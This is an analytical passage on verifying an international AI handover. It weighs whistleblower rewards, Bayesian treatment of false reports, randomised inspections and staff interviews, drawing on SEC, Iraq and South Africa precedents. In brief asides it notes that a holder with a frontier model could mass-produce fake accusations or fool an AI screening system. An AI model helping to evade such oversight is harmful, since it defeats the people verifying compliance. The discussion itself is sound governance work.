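The latest figures, in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), show awards recovering from a poor year:

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awards | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | over $158 million | 65 |

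In 2026 the SEC paid about one person for every 400 tips it received, but cases can take years, so many of the awards were for older tips. The average award was about $2.4 million, but one award of more than $50 million made up nearly a third of the total. According to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), three other people received about $570,000 between them, and the commission turned down 275 claimants in 2025.

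An insider deciding whether to report would find it hard to predict her reward. SEC awards totaled around $600 million in 2023 and around $60 million in 2025. They depend on how many cases the SEC brings and how large the sanctions are, and both have fallen since 2023.

### When there is no fine to share

The SEC can pay informants a share of the sanctions it collects because its cases bring in money. The draft agreement on superintelligence relies on penalties that raise no money, such as the loss of AI hardware, so there would be no fund to pay informants. The worst violations might also be the least likely to bring in money, since a state that had gained a decisive advantage from a hidden programme would be very unlikely to pay a fine.

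A government taking over from a private laboratory could fund rewards from fines, but the fines would have to be large. California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million. Even if its whistleblowers could claim 30% of the maximum, they would get only $300,000, and the maximum penalty itself would be too small to qualify under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. If the government paid the laboratory for its models and chips, it could instead hold back part of the price for a few years and pay any reward from that money. For a handover by a state, the member states could pay into a common fund in advance. The fund might need to reward only one or two informants in a decade, so it could offer each of them far more than the SEC usually does.

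Beri and Baker cite the economist Yehonatan Givati, who finds that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with the whistleblower's personal cost. Both are high in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest paying a larger share than the SEC does. But they want the reward to stay below the fine, because otherwise a wrongdoer and an informant could break the law together, pay the fine out of the reward and split what was left.

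Without a fine, that safeguard disappears, and a group of engineers could copy a model just so that one of them could report it. The inspectorate could prevent this by paying only bystanders, while still giving immunity from prosecution to the first participant who confesses. In case A there may be no bystanders, so immunity alone would have to be enough of an incentive to report.

### A reward for reporting chip smuggling

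American legislators have tried to extend the SEC's model to AI hardware. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, about illegal exports of AI chips, and would let them report anonymously. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers of Congress in 2025. When Rahman (2026) wrote *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the Senate had passed the bill but the House of Representatives had not.

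The bill would cover an informant who reported that a hidden programme abroad was buying smuggled American chips, but not one who reported a retained copy or a programme running on legally bought chips. Rahman suggests a parallel scheme for unauthorised training runs. He is concerned with distributed training, in which a developer splits a run among many sites connected over the internet, each too small to require registration. He estimates that 101 such sites, with about $91 million of hardware, could match the computation used for GPT-4.

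Spreading out the chips hides them from satellites but requires more people to install and maintain them. If each of the 101 sites needed two technicians of its own, about 200 more people would have something to report, though many might not know what the machines were for. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. Such programmes would therefore help most with a handover by a laboratory to its own government.

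### Whether payment works

The main evidence that money encourages reporting comes from research on fraud. The US government pays for a lot of medical care, and employees who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, but only 14% of frauds in industries where such lawsuits were not available. They found no sign that the stronger incentive had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

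This is a large difference, but the industries being compared also differ in other ways. The sample also contains only exposed frauds, so the percentages show who found them but not what share of employees who knew of a fraud reported it. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, avoid part of this problem by using court decisions that made the same kind of lawsuit more rewarding. Afterwards, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. If higher rewards had mostly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

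Laboratory experiments give similar results. Beri and Baker cite a review by Wallmeier (2023), which finds that rewards make people more likely to report. The results are mixed on whether money "crowds out" moral motives, meaning that people who would have reported out of conscience don't report when offered a reward. Financial motives played a part in only 27% of Beri and Baker's cases, but few of the whistleblowers they studied had used a channel that could pay them.

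None of this research covers people who take money from an international body to report their own government. Their neighbours might see them as spies, and the government could easily encourage that view. Offering rewards might therefore deter some principled informants, especially in a country where the treaty is unpopular. An inspectorate could let informants decline the reward or give it to charity, but people might still suspect them.

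### Rotblat's objection

Rotblat thought rewards might sometimes be useful but that people should report mainly out of moral obligation. He worried that offering money would encourage false reports. Szilard's version of the scheme is particularly vulnerable to this because the informant receives a million dollars before the inspectorate finds out whether the report is true.

An inspectorate can answer much of the objection by delaying payment. The SEC pays nothing until a case has succeeded and it has collected the money, so somebody who invents a story usually gets nothing. Beri and Baker also argue that compliance depends on how often false reports succeed, rather than on how many people send them. If false reports often led to punishment, a laboratory might expect to be punished whether or not it obeyed the rules, and would have less reason to obey them.

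Delayed payment does not stop people from guessing, though. Suppose an accountant sees an odd invoice and thinks there is a 2% chance that it belongs to a hidden programme. She might ordinarily ignore it. But with $1 million on offer and nothing to lose by reporting it, she would gain $20,000 on average. Her report would be honest, but if many people reason as she does, most of their reports will be wrong.

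Rotblat proposed three safeguards against hoaxes. The authority would disregard anonymous reports, investigate informants before acting on their reports, and perhaps penalize deliberately false information. Disregarding anonymous reports would exclude the people in most danger, and even investigating an informant might draw attention to her if investigators asked about her at work. Penalties seem reasonable for proven lies, but an honest informant whose evidence disappears may fear that the inspectorate will think she lied.

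### How much one report proves

The value of a report depends on how often honest handovers produce one as well. Suppose that before anyone says anything, the inspectorate puts the chance of a retained copy at 5%. If there is a copy, somebody reports it 30% of the time. The leak formula gives about the same figure for case A after six years at a reporting rate of 1%. If there is no copy, somebody still reports one 3% of the time, through error or malice. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a copy after a report is

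(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.34

A report therefore raises the chance from 5% to about 34%. That is easily enough to justify an investigation, although the report is still more likely to be false than true.

Suppose the inspectorate introduces a reward, and the two rates rise to 45% and 9%. The table shows what would happen over 2,000 handovers, of which 100 involve a retained copy and 1,900 are honest. No inspectorate will ever see that many, but using 2,000 gives whole numbers, which are easier to compare.

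| | Without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Retained copies that someone reports | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Honest handovers that someone reports | 57 of 1,900 | 171 of 1,900 |
| Chance of a copy after a report | 34% | 21% |
| Chance of a copy after silence | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The reward exposes 15 more violations and produces 114 more false reports. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how easily the inspectorate can weed out the false ones. If screening kept 90% of true reports and discarded 80% of false ones, about 40 true reports and 34 false ones would get through, so a report that passed would have a 54% chance of being right. The inspectorate would then investigate about 75 handovers and find 40 violations, compared with 87 handovers and 30 violations without the reward. With the reward but no screening, it would have to investigate 216 handovers.

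All these rates are invented, and the real ones might be much less favourable. A reward that tripled false reports and hardly changed the number of true ones would do more harm than good.

#### What silence proves

Silence is much weaker evidence than a report. Without a reward, silence lowers the chance of a retained copy only from 5% to 3.7%, because 70% of violations go unreported. For silence to lower the chance to 1%, insiders would have to report about 81% of violations. A rate that high may be realistic for a large hidden programme with many unhappy workers, but probably not for six people hiding a copy on a drive.

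Even these figures hold only if the channel works. If a censor is stopping reports, their absence is not evidence of compliance, so an inspectorate should give silence weight only after testing the channel. It would also need a rough estimate of how often insiders report real violations, which Szilard's game of hidden bombs was meant to measure.

### Portnoy's three steps

Portnoy noted that several advocates of inspection by the people had seen the problem of false reports, but none had tried to solve it. He looked at the European Commission on Human Rights as a model, because it received complaints from individuals against their governments. From its founding in 1953 to September 1970, it received over 4,600 applications. It declared about 4,400 of them inadmissible without asking the government concerned for comments, and rejected about 150 more after hearing from the government. After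 it combined complaints that raised the same issue, only about 18 cases went on to the Committee of Ministers or the European Court of Human Rights.

He proposed a similar procedure for arms control:

1. The authority passes a report about one country to a rival power, which compares it with its own satellite photographs and other intelligence and decides whether to go on.
2. If the rival still has serious concerns, the accused government answers the report. It may supply documents and, where necessary, allow an inspection.
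3. If the government can't or won't show that it is complying, or correct the violation, the other parties apply sanctions.

The European figures show that a small institution can deal with thousands of complaints without a diplomatic crisis over each one. They don't show that it can tell true complaints from false ones, because the Commission could reject an application on formal grounds, for instance if the applicant had not yet tried the courts at home. A mistaken rejection usually harmed the person who had complained, but if an inspectorate wrongly rejects a report of a retained copy, every other party to the handover is in danger.

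Portnoy's first step also differs from the European one because a rival power, rather than a neutral body, does the filtering. He realised that this could expose legitimate military secrets, and he thought a rival might sincerely consider an inspection essential while the accused government saw it as a pretext for spying. But he expected both sides to be reasonable if they wanted the agreement to last.

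Satellites and power records could help check a report of a secret data centre. If the report is of a retained copy of a model, investigators could at first do little more than check the laboratory's own records to see whether the named engineer had access to the model, whether the model existed on the date given, and whether a large transfer of data left the building. A report that conflicts with the records is probably false, unless the records themselves are false, but one that matches them could still come from a well-informed liar. Investigators could check further by questioning the informant and her colleagues separately.

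### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, is the standard example of a false informant whom governments believed. He arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans sent about a hundred reports of his claims to the Americans, who knew him by the code name Curveball. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used the claims in his speech to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Searches after the invasion found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

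There had been warnings. CIA officers could not question him themselves until 2004. Satellite photographs showed a wall across a route he said the trucks used, but analysts decided the Iraqis might have put it there to deceive them. A second informant, whom American military intelligence had already marked as a fabricator, seemed to support the story.

The hundred reports all came from one man, so they should have counted as one piece of evidence. In the example above, two independent reports would raise the chance of a retained copy to 84% without a reward and 57% with one. If both reports go back to the same person or the same rumour, the chance stays close to what it was after one report. An inspectorate that receives summaries from national agencies may be unable to tell whether reports are independent unless it can speak to the sources.

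The analysts' prior beliefs mattered too. An inspectorate that starts with 50% confidence instead of 5% reaches 91% after a single unrewarded report, and may then explain away evidence that doesn't fit. It could reduce this risk by having a team that had no part in the original suspicion argue that the report is false.

Delaying the reward would not have stopped Curveball, because he wanted asylum. An inspectorate can hold back a million dollars for a year while it investigates, but it can't reasonably leave an informant within reach of the government she has accused. States could give her temporary protection immediately and decide on permanent residence later, though this would still tempt some people to make false reports in order to leave their country.

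### Flooding by a violator

False reports may also come from the violator. A flood of them could overwhelm the authority, as Portnoy feared. Rotblat thought a government might also use them to discredit the reporting system. A few dramatic accusations that proved false could make inspectors reluctant to act on the next one.

The SEC has had something like this happen, apparently without any violator behind it. According to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024), two people sent over 14,000 of the 24,980 tips the commission received in 2024, and nearly 7,000 the year before. Without their tips, the total would have fallen slightly since 2022 instead of doubling. The commission could at least see that these tips came from two people, whereas a violator would use thousands of false names.

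AI makes this easier because it can write any number of different, plausible accusations. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes whistleblowers' lawyers who say that AI is already causing a surge of tips, some of which may lead to strong cases. The SEC's total fell slightly in 2026, so the surge isn't visible there. But an outgoing holder that has secretly kept a frontier model would be unusually well equipped to produce convincing fakes.

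In the example without a reward, 30 of the 87 reports were true. If violators added 900 fakes that the inspectorate couldn't distinguish from the rest, only 3% of the reports would be true. Hiring more staff would help up to a point. Beri and Baker note complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people sorting tens of thousands of tips a year, or hundreds per person.

Limiting who can send priority reports would probably be more effective. At each regular visit to the inspectorate, an employee could draw a sealed one-time code at random from a box. A report with a valid code would have to come from someone who had visited or had obtained a visitor's code, but the inspectorate would not know whose code it was. With 300 staff each visiting four times a year, there could be at most 1,200 such reports a year. A violator could still force loyal employees to give up their codes, but it would have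 to involve them in the deception. Most builders and suppliers would have no code, so the inspectorate would need to keep an open channel for them and accept that it might be flooded.

### Responding at random

A true report creates a further danger for the person who made it. If inspectors come only after somebody has talked, the violator can infer from their arrival that somebody has. In case A there would be six suspects, and the violator might only need to frighten each of them in advance.

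The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model has three players: a principal who can intervene, an agent who may break the rules, and a monitor who sees what the agent does and can report it. The agent can't see the report, only whether the principal intervenes, and threatens to punish the monitor if that happens.

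Suppose the principal intervenes after every report and never otherwise. If the agent's threat works, the monitor stays silent, the principal doesn't intervene and the agent never has to carry out the threat. The agent therefore loses almost nothing by intimidating the monitor. If the principal sometimes intervenes without a report, the agent will sometimes have to either punish a monitor who stayed loyal or let the threat lapse. In a hidden programme, punishing her could mean losing a scarce specialist and giving her colleagues a reason to talk. The principal therefore must not be too much more likely to intervene after a report than after silence.

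An inspectorate might inspect after 80% of reports and in 20% of cases without a report. In the example without a reward, a violator who saw inspectors arrive could then be only 63% sure that someone had reported him, whereas under the simpler rule he could be certain.

The drawbacks are considerable. Over the same 2,000 handovers, the number of inspections would rise from 87 to about 450, and more than 400 of them would disturb an honest holder, instead of 57. If every inspection of a violator succeeded, the inspectorate would find 38 retained copies instead of 30, some of them by luck, but it would not act on true reports of six violations. If insiders felt safer and reported 60% of violations, it would find 56 copies. An inspection would then become a stronger sign of a report again, because 86% of the inspections of violators would follow one.

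Ignoring a true report is hard to defend when the violator may need only three months. An inspectorate could inspect after every report but wait a random number of days first, and also make some inspections when there has been no report. The delay would give the violator a little more time, but it would be less obvious that a report had prompted any particular visit. This suits case B best, since data centres would probably have routine inspections anyway and an extra one need not look suspicious. Searching engineers' homes at random to protect an informant in case A would be much harder to justify.

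Some evidence suggests that people talk more freely under this kind of protection. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint no longer proved that anyone had complained. Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose several-fold. A factory worker who complains about a supervisor risks much less than an engineer who accuses her government, but both have to worry about being identified.

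A reward could undo this protection if it made the informant suddenly rich. The inspectorate would have to pay her abroad or in small amounts over several years, and she would have to believe it would keep paying after the people who made the promise had left.

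## Interviews with current and departing staff

Interviews can expose a violation even if everyone involved wants to hide it, whereas protection and rewards only work on insiders who decide to report. Inspectors question people separately, then compare their answers with each other and with records such as access logs and staff lists. People who describe what really happened will mostly agree without preparing, while people with something to hide have to settle on a story, remember it, and guess which parts the inspectors will ask about.

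### How separate accounts expose a false one

Suppose a laboratory claims that a team of 20 spent the spring improving a speech model, when the team was training an undeclared frontier model. Inspectors who ask what the project was for will probably hear 20 matching answers. The answers may differ on details the team had no reason to rehearse, such as who sat nearest the door, or what broke in March and who fixed it.

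The psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, interviewed pairs of people who had either eaten lunch together in a restaurant or only claimed to. Ordinary opening questions did little to distinguish the liars from the truth-tellers. When interviewers asked about the restaurant's layout and had each person draw it, comparing the answers within each pair identified up to 80% of the pairs correctly. The liars had little time to prepare and little to lose, so a team protecting a hidden programme would probably be harder to catch.

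Inspectors can also hold back what they already know. Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, taught some police trainees to question suspects about a staged theft before revealing the evidence against them. They told guilty suspects from innocent ones 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the other trainees. An inspector with a log showing that an engineer copied a checkpoint on 3 May should begin by asking which checkpoints she moved that spring. An honest engineer will probably mention the copy or say that she can't remember. An engineer who is hiding the copy may leave it out, and her account will then contradict the log.

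Each liar adds pairs of accounts that have to match. Six people make 15 pairs, and 150 people make 11,175. If any two false accounts have a 1% chance of clashing noticeably, and the clashes are independent, the chance of at least one clash is 14% for six people and practically 100% for 150.

But honest people misremember too. If any two honest accounts had the same 1% chance of contradicting each other, interviews with 300 innocent staff would produce about 450 contradictions. Inspectors therefore have to focus on things people rarely get wrong, such as which project they spent six months on, and on contradictions that cluster around one team, date or machine. Answers that match word for word would also be suspicious.

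The six people who kept a copy of the model in case A can describe their jobs accurately and leave out one afternoon. The 150 people running the hidden programme in case B have to invent a whole year of work, so interviews are much more likely to expose them, provided that inspectors know whom to interview.

### Proposals for interviewing AI staff

An early version of the idea appears briefly in a survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The survey suggests that inspectors visiting an AI developer hold semi-structured interviews with key staff, in which they work from a list of topics but can follow up on anything interesting. The interviews are meant to let staff raise security concerns rather than to catch them lying. The survey also mentions that developers could avoid such inspections by doing the work in an organisation that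 has not registered as an AI developer.

Interviews are little help if inspectors talk to the wrong people, however good their technique. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state may be able to give a very credible account of what one team did, but will find it hard to show that no other team exists. In a handover, interviews with declared staff are good evidence about declared work, but they provide evidence of a hidden programme only if someone has noticed a colleague disappear or a budget that doesn't add up.

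Scher and Thiergart want international inspectors to interview AI staff in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. They estimate that states could set this up in less than a year, but that gives little indication of how many liars the interviews would catch. A neutral location also protects an engineer less if their family is still at home.

Baker and colleagues are more concerned about protecting secrets, and would limit interviews to narrow, agreed questions like those in their whistleblower visits. This limit conflicts with the evidence on how interviewers catch liars. A team that has seen the questions can rehearse its answers, and an inspector who can't ask follow-up questions loses much of what makes a semi-structured interview useful.

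As a compromise, the two sides could approve a list of, say, 200 questions, none about algorithms. On the morning of the interviews, the inspectors would draw 20 at random. They would ask everyone in the team the same 20 that day, so that they could compare the answers. Conspirators would have to rehearse all 200 to be safe. Questions about people, places and dates seem particularly suitable, because they reveal little about how a model works.

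Baker and colleagues also suggest asking employees for information that should match their employer's declaration, such as a list of the checkpoints they remember, without showing them the declaration first. Even a loyal engineer has no particular reason to lie if she doesn't know what the declaration leaves out.

#### Who else is in the room

Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. This would make sense if a private laboratory were handing over to its own government, since that government wants the truth and can also protect its citizens from a foreign recruiter. If the state is the outgoing holder, however, the party under suspicion would be overseeing the interview. A lawyer chosen by the interviewee could also protect her against misconduct, though a determined government could pressure the lawyer.

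The inspectors' nationality also matters. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers. A Chinese engineer might speak more freely to a Brazilian than to an American, and her government might worry less about recruitment. She would still need to know who would receive her answers. The sharing rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the technical body pass them to the American and Chinese governments, so sending the observer out of the room would achieve very little.

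Harack and colleagues think that personnel-based checks risk exposing many more secrets than hardware-based ones, and may not suit sensitive projects. A monitoring device can be built to report a single fact, but an engineer in a long interview may reveal more than she intends. AI might reduce this problem. Scher and Thiergart describe systems that would analyse sensitive material and release only a harmless result. They think these systems could take one to four years to develop. Such a system could compare 300 interview transcripts and report to the inspectors only that four people disagree about where a certain cluster was in June. However, both sides would have to trust the system, and an outgoing holder with its own frontier model might know how to fool it.

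### Signed statements from staff

Scher proposes a cheaper method, in which organisations periodically submit signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, declaring that no restricted research is under way or planned. He bases this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American chief executives and finance directors to certify their company's accounts and punishes those who knowingly certify false ones. He expects the method to fail against a highly competent adversary.

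The arithmetic supports him for case A. If inspectors drew five signatories at random from a technical staff of 300, there would be a 90% chance that none of the six people with the copy was among them. All five would then sign a false statement in good faith. In case B, if the 150 members of the hidden programme still held declared jobs, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the five knew the statement was false. A laboratory that chose the signatories itself could leave out anyone who knew, so the inspectorate should insist on choosing the signatories.

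For a handover, it would be better if everyone signed a statement about their own actions rather than the whole organisation's. An engineer can list every place she moved the weights, but she can't honestly swear that no copy exists anywhere. The six would each have to put a lie in writing, which might unsettle one of them. Inspectors could also compare the statements with the logs.

### The right to interview under the Chemical Weapons Convention

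The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, gives inspectors an explicit right to interview anyone who works at the facility they are inspecting, in order to establish relevant facts. But representatives of the inspected state attend the interview and may object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes to the state in writing for an answer. The inspectors may record any refusal in their report.

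These rules suit a chemical plant manager who has to explain why one month's output looks odd, but not a chemist who knows about a secret store, because she would have to reveal it in front of her own government. Under a handover treaty that copied the clause, staff would help explain the outgoing holder's records but would probably make very few disclosures.

Syria shows how much inspectors can learn from interviews when a state doesn't cooperate. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a team to check its declaration. The team compared what Syrian officials told it with documents and with samples from the sites. By the end of 2024 it had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. After ten years, inspectors could tell that the declaration was unreliable but still couldn't say exactly what was missing.

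### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors then spent years interviewing Iraqi officials and scientists, usually with government minders present.

For four years Iraq denied that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. It could not maintain this denial once inspectors compared its account with records held by others. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and Iraqi officials had no convincing explanation. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it still denied putting them into weapons.

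Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UN inspectors interviewed him in Amman on 22 August. By then the Iraqi government had admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, blamed Kamel for the concealment, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found about half a million pages of documents. It apparently assumed that he would tell the inspectors everything and wanted to do so first. Much of the benefit of his defection therefore came before the inspectors interviewed him.

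Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991 on his orders. The documents had confirmed what he said about the programmes, but this claim was much harder to verify because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and kept few records. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that he had been largely right. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and the group found no sign that it had resumed producing chemical weapons.

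#### The right to private interviews

In November 2002 the Security Council tried to remove the minders. Resolution 1441 gave inspectors private access to anyone they wished to interview, at a place of their choice. They could hold interviews outside Iraq and help interviewees and their families travel. Iraq also had to name everyone who had worked on the banned programmes.

Hans Blix, who led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had supplied only about 400 names. The UN already knew of more than 3,500 people from interviews and documents in the 1990s. An inspectorate should therefore compile its own list of an AI laboratory's staff before asking the laboratory for one.

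By late January Blix's team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at a government office. By 7 March the team had asked 38 people and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix said that he would soon request interviews abroad, but the inspectors left Iraq on 18 March without holding any abroad.

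Given what the Survey Group found, most of the scientists who refused probably had no current weapons to reveal, though many people took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding some. Even innocent scientists had good reason to fear that their government might suspect them of saying too much. If innocent and guilty staff are equally likely to refuse, a refusal is no evidence either way. The government also had reasons to obstruct inspectors besides hiding weapons. Harack and colleagues cite research suggesting that Saddam Hussein worried about inspectors revealing how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could have used to attack his regime.

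In a late concession in February 2003, Iraq gave Blix the names of 83 people who, it said, had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Blix welcomed the list because inspectors could question these people separately about events that had left few documents. A laboratory that deletes copies of a model before a handover could keep a similar list, and the inspectorate could interview the people on it within days instead of after 12 years.

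### South Africa's dismantled weapons

South Africa's position was closer to that of an honest outgoing holder than Iraq's, because Iraq was trying to persuade inspectors who had caught it lying. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of South Africa's six nuclear weapons and an unfinished seventh. The country recovered the highly enriched uranium from them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, without saying that some of it had come from bombs.

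De Klerk revealed this in March 1993, after inspectors had been checking the declaration for more than a year. As far as is publicly known, none of the staff they had met had given the secret away. This is a warning about interviews, although the declaration of nuclear material had been correct and the inspectors had not been looking for old weapons.

After the announcement, the IAEA sent a larger team that included nuclear weapons specialists. South Africa let them go wherever they asked. They examined the former weapons facilities, went through the dismantling records and talked to people who had worked in the programme. The hardest question was whether the country had made more enriched uranium than it had declared. An early comparison of the enrichment plant's inputs and outputs showed an apparent discrepancy, so the team worked through years of operating records. In September 1993 the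 IAEA reported that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, and that it had found no sign that any sensitive part of the programme remained.

The inspectors reached this conclusion even though South Africa had destroyed most of its weapons documents, including the designs. But it had kept records of the dismantling, and an independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, had followed the process for the government. An outgoing AI holder could appoint a similar auditor before the first deletion, preferably one the inspectorate had approved.

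But the South African case is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. Interviews helped inspectors understand the records, but they also relied heavily on the uranium balance to rule out a hidden bomb. No such balance is possible for a copied model, so inspectors in an AI handover would have to rely more on interviews, and the holder might be much less willing to help than South Africa was.

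### What departing staff know

Some of the best witnesses will have left before the inspectors arrive. If a laboratory with 300 technical staff loses 15% of them each year, about 90 people will have left in the two years before the handover. Their old managers no longer supervise them, and the remaining staff may have forgotten what those who left know. The value of their knowledge depends on when they left.

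| When the person left | What they may know | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| A year or more before the handover | Old models, early copies and who had access to them | For years, although memories fade |
| Shortly before the handover | Unusual transfers of data, or colleagues who moved to a project nobody would discuss | Months, while inspectors can still follow it up |
| At the handover, to join the custodian | The full history of the declared models | For years, but it doesn't cover later work |
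| After the handover | Whether the outgoing holder is still developing AI | Perhaps only weeks, because a hidden programme can move |

Technical knowledge goes out of date fastest, so a researcher who left 18 months ago may know little about the current model's design. An inspectorate doesn't need the design, and the researcher may still be able to tell it what it does need to know, such as that in 2025 somebody sent a checkpoint to a contractor for testing and nobody asked for it back. That information stays useful as long as the contractor has the file.

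#### What binds them

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign unusually strict agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released most former staff from the ban on criticism.

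Secret agreements like these are a particular problem for interviews. An inspector would normally start by asking whether anything prevents the interviewee from answering fully, but someone who had signed could not have answered truthfully without breaking the agreement.

Companies have since become more careful about such clauses. Anthropic promised in its 2024 safety policy not to use them in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. But confidentiality agreements are still normal, and they can cover what an inspectorate wants to know, such as where a company kept its checkpoints. Some staff also remain tied to their employer after they stop working. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British researchers to non-compete clauses lasting up to a year, while continuing to pay them. Researchers on such leave have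 time for an interview, but may not want to antagonise a company that is still paying them.

Former staff continued to speak publicly in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. The same week Zoë Hitzig explained in the *New York Times* that she had left OpenAI over its move into advertising. People will evidently criticise a former employer under their own names. But such public statements contain few facts an inspector could check, partly because former staff still owe the company confidentiality, and partly because they are usually objecting to its direction rather than reporting a secret violation. In a private interview, an inspector could ask the same people about servers, dates and colleagues if the company waived confidentiality.

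### An exit interview for case A

An exit interview for case A has to give the six people with the copy a chance to confess or make a mistake, and give the other 294 technical staff a chance to mention something whose importance they haven't noticed. It might work like this:

1. **Secure the records.** Before anyone announces the interviews, the inspectorate takes copies of access logs, purchase records for storage, badge entries and job histories. The six then can't adjust the records to fit their story.
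2. **Interview everyone.** Each person spends 90 minutes with two inspectors in a building the inspectorate controls, within two weeks of the transfer. Staff who left in the previous two years receive an invitation and a waiver of their confidentiality agreements.
3. **Ask for a history before asking for a denial.** Interviewees list every checkpoint they handled, every place it went and everyone who had access to it. Only then do the inspectors ask whether they know of a copy outside the inventory.
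4. **Compare.** Inspectors check each account against the others and the logs, looking for a checkpoint, machine or week that people describe differently.
5. **Call some people back.** The second round includes everyone with an unexplained contradiction and an equal number of people chosen at random, so that a second invitation doesn't mark anyone as a suspect or an informant.
6. **Leave a way back.** Everyone signs their own history and hears that the first participant to confess will receive immunity. The inspectors offer another meeting a year later, when the six may have fallen out.

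Attendance at interviews should be compulsory, but nobody's pay should depend on what they say. The custodian can require the staff it takes on to attend. The outgoing holder could withhold a final payment from people leaving the field until they attend.

The first round would take 900 hours of inspectors' time, and a second round of 60 one-hour interviews would add 120. The total is about half a working year for one person, which would cost very little compared with a data centre.

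The chance that interviews expose the copying depends mainly on whether other people remember any sign of it. Suppose 20 colleagues used the same storage system, and each has a 5% chance of having noticed something odd and mentioning it when asked. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If each of the six thieves also has a 5% chance of confessing or slipping up, the chance that at least one of them does is 26%, and the combined chance is 74%. If the thieves were careful and their colleagues noticed nothing, the chance falls to 26%. All these figures are guesses, and an honest laboratory would also produce plenty of odd recollections. Most of what the interviews turned up would be a reason to examine a particular server more closely, and very little of it would be proof.

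### Whether anyone can spot a liar

The exit interview relies on comparing facts because people are bad at judging honesty from behaviour. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of studies involving more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Police officers and others who deal with liars professionally did no better than students. An inspector's feeling that an engineer seemed nervous should therefore count for almost nothing, especially since any engineer would have reason to be nervous.

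#### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. Scher lists polygraphs as an additional way to screen researchers and officials, and notes that all CIA and NSA staff must take them. He accepts that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined an agency testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed that the polygraph was more accurate than the evidence justified and that the agency could choose how suspicious a reading had to be before someone failed.

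| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient enough to spare most innocent employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

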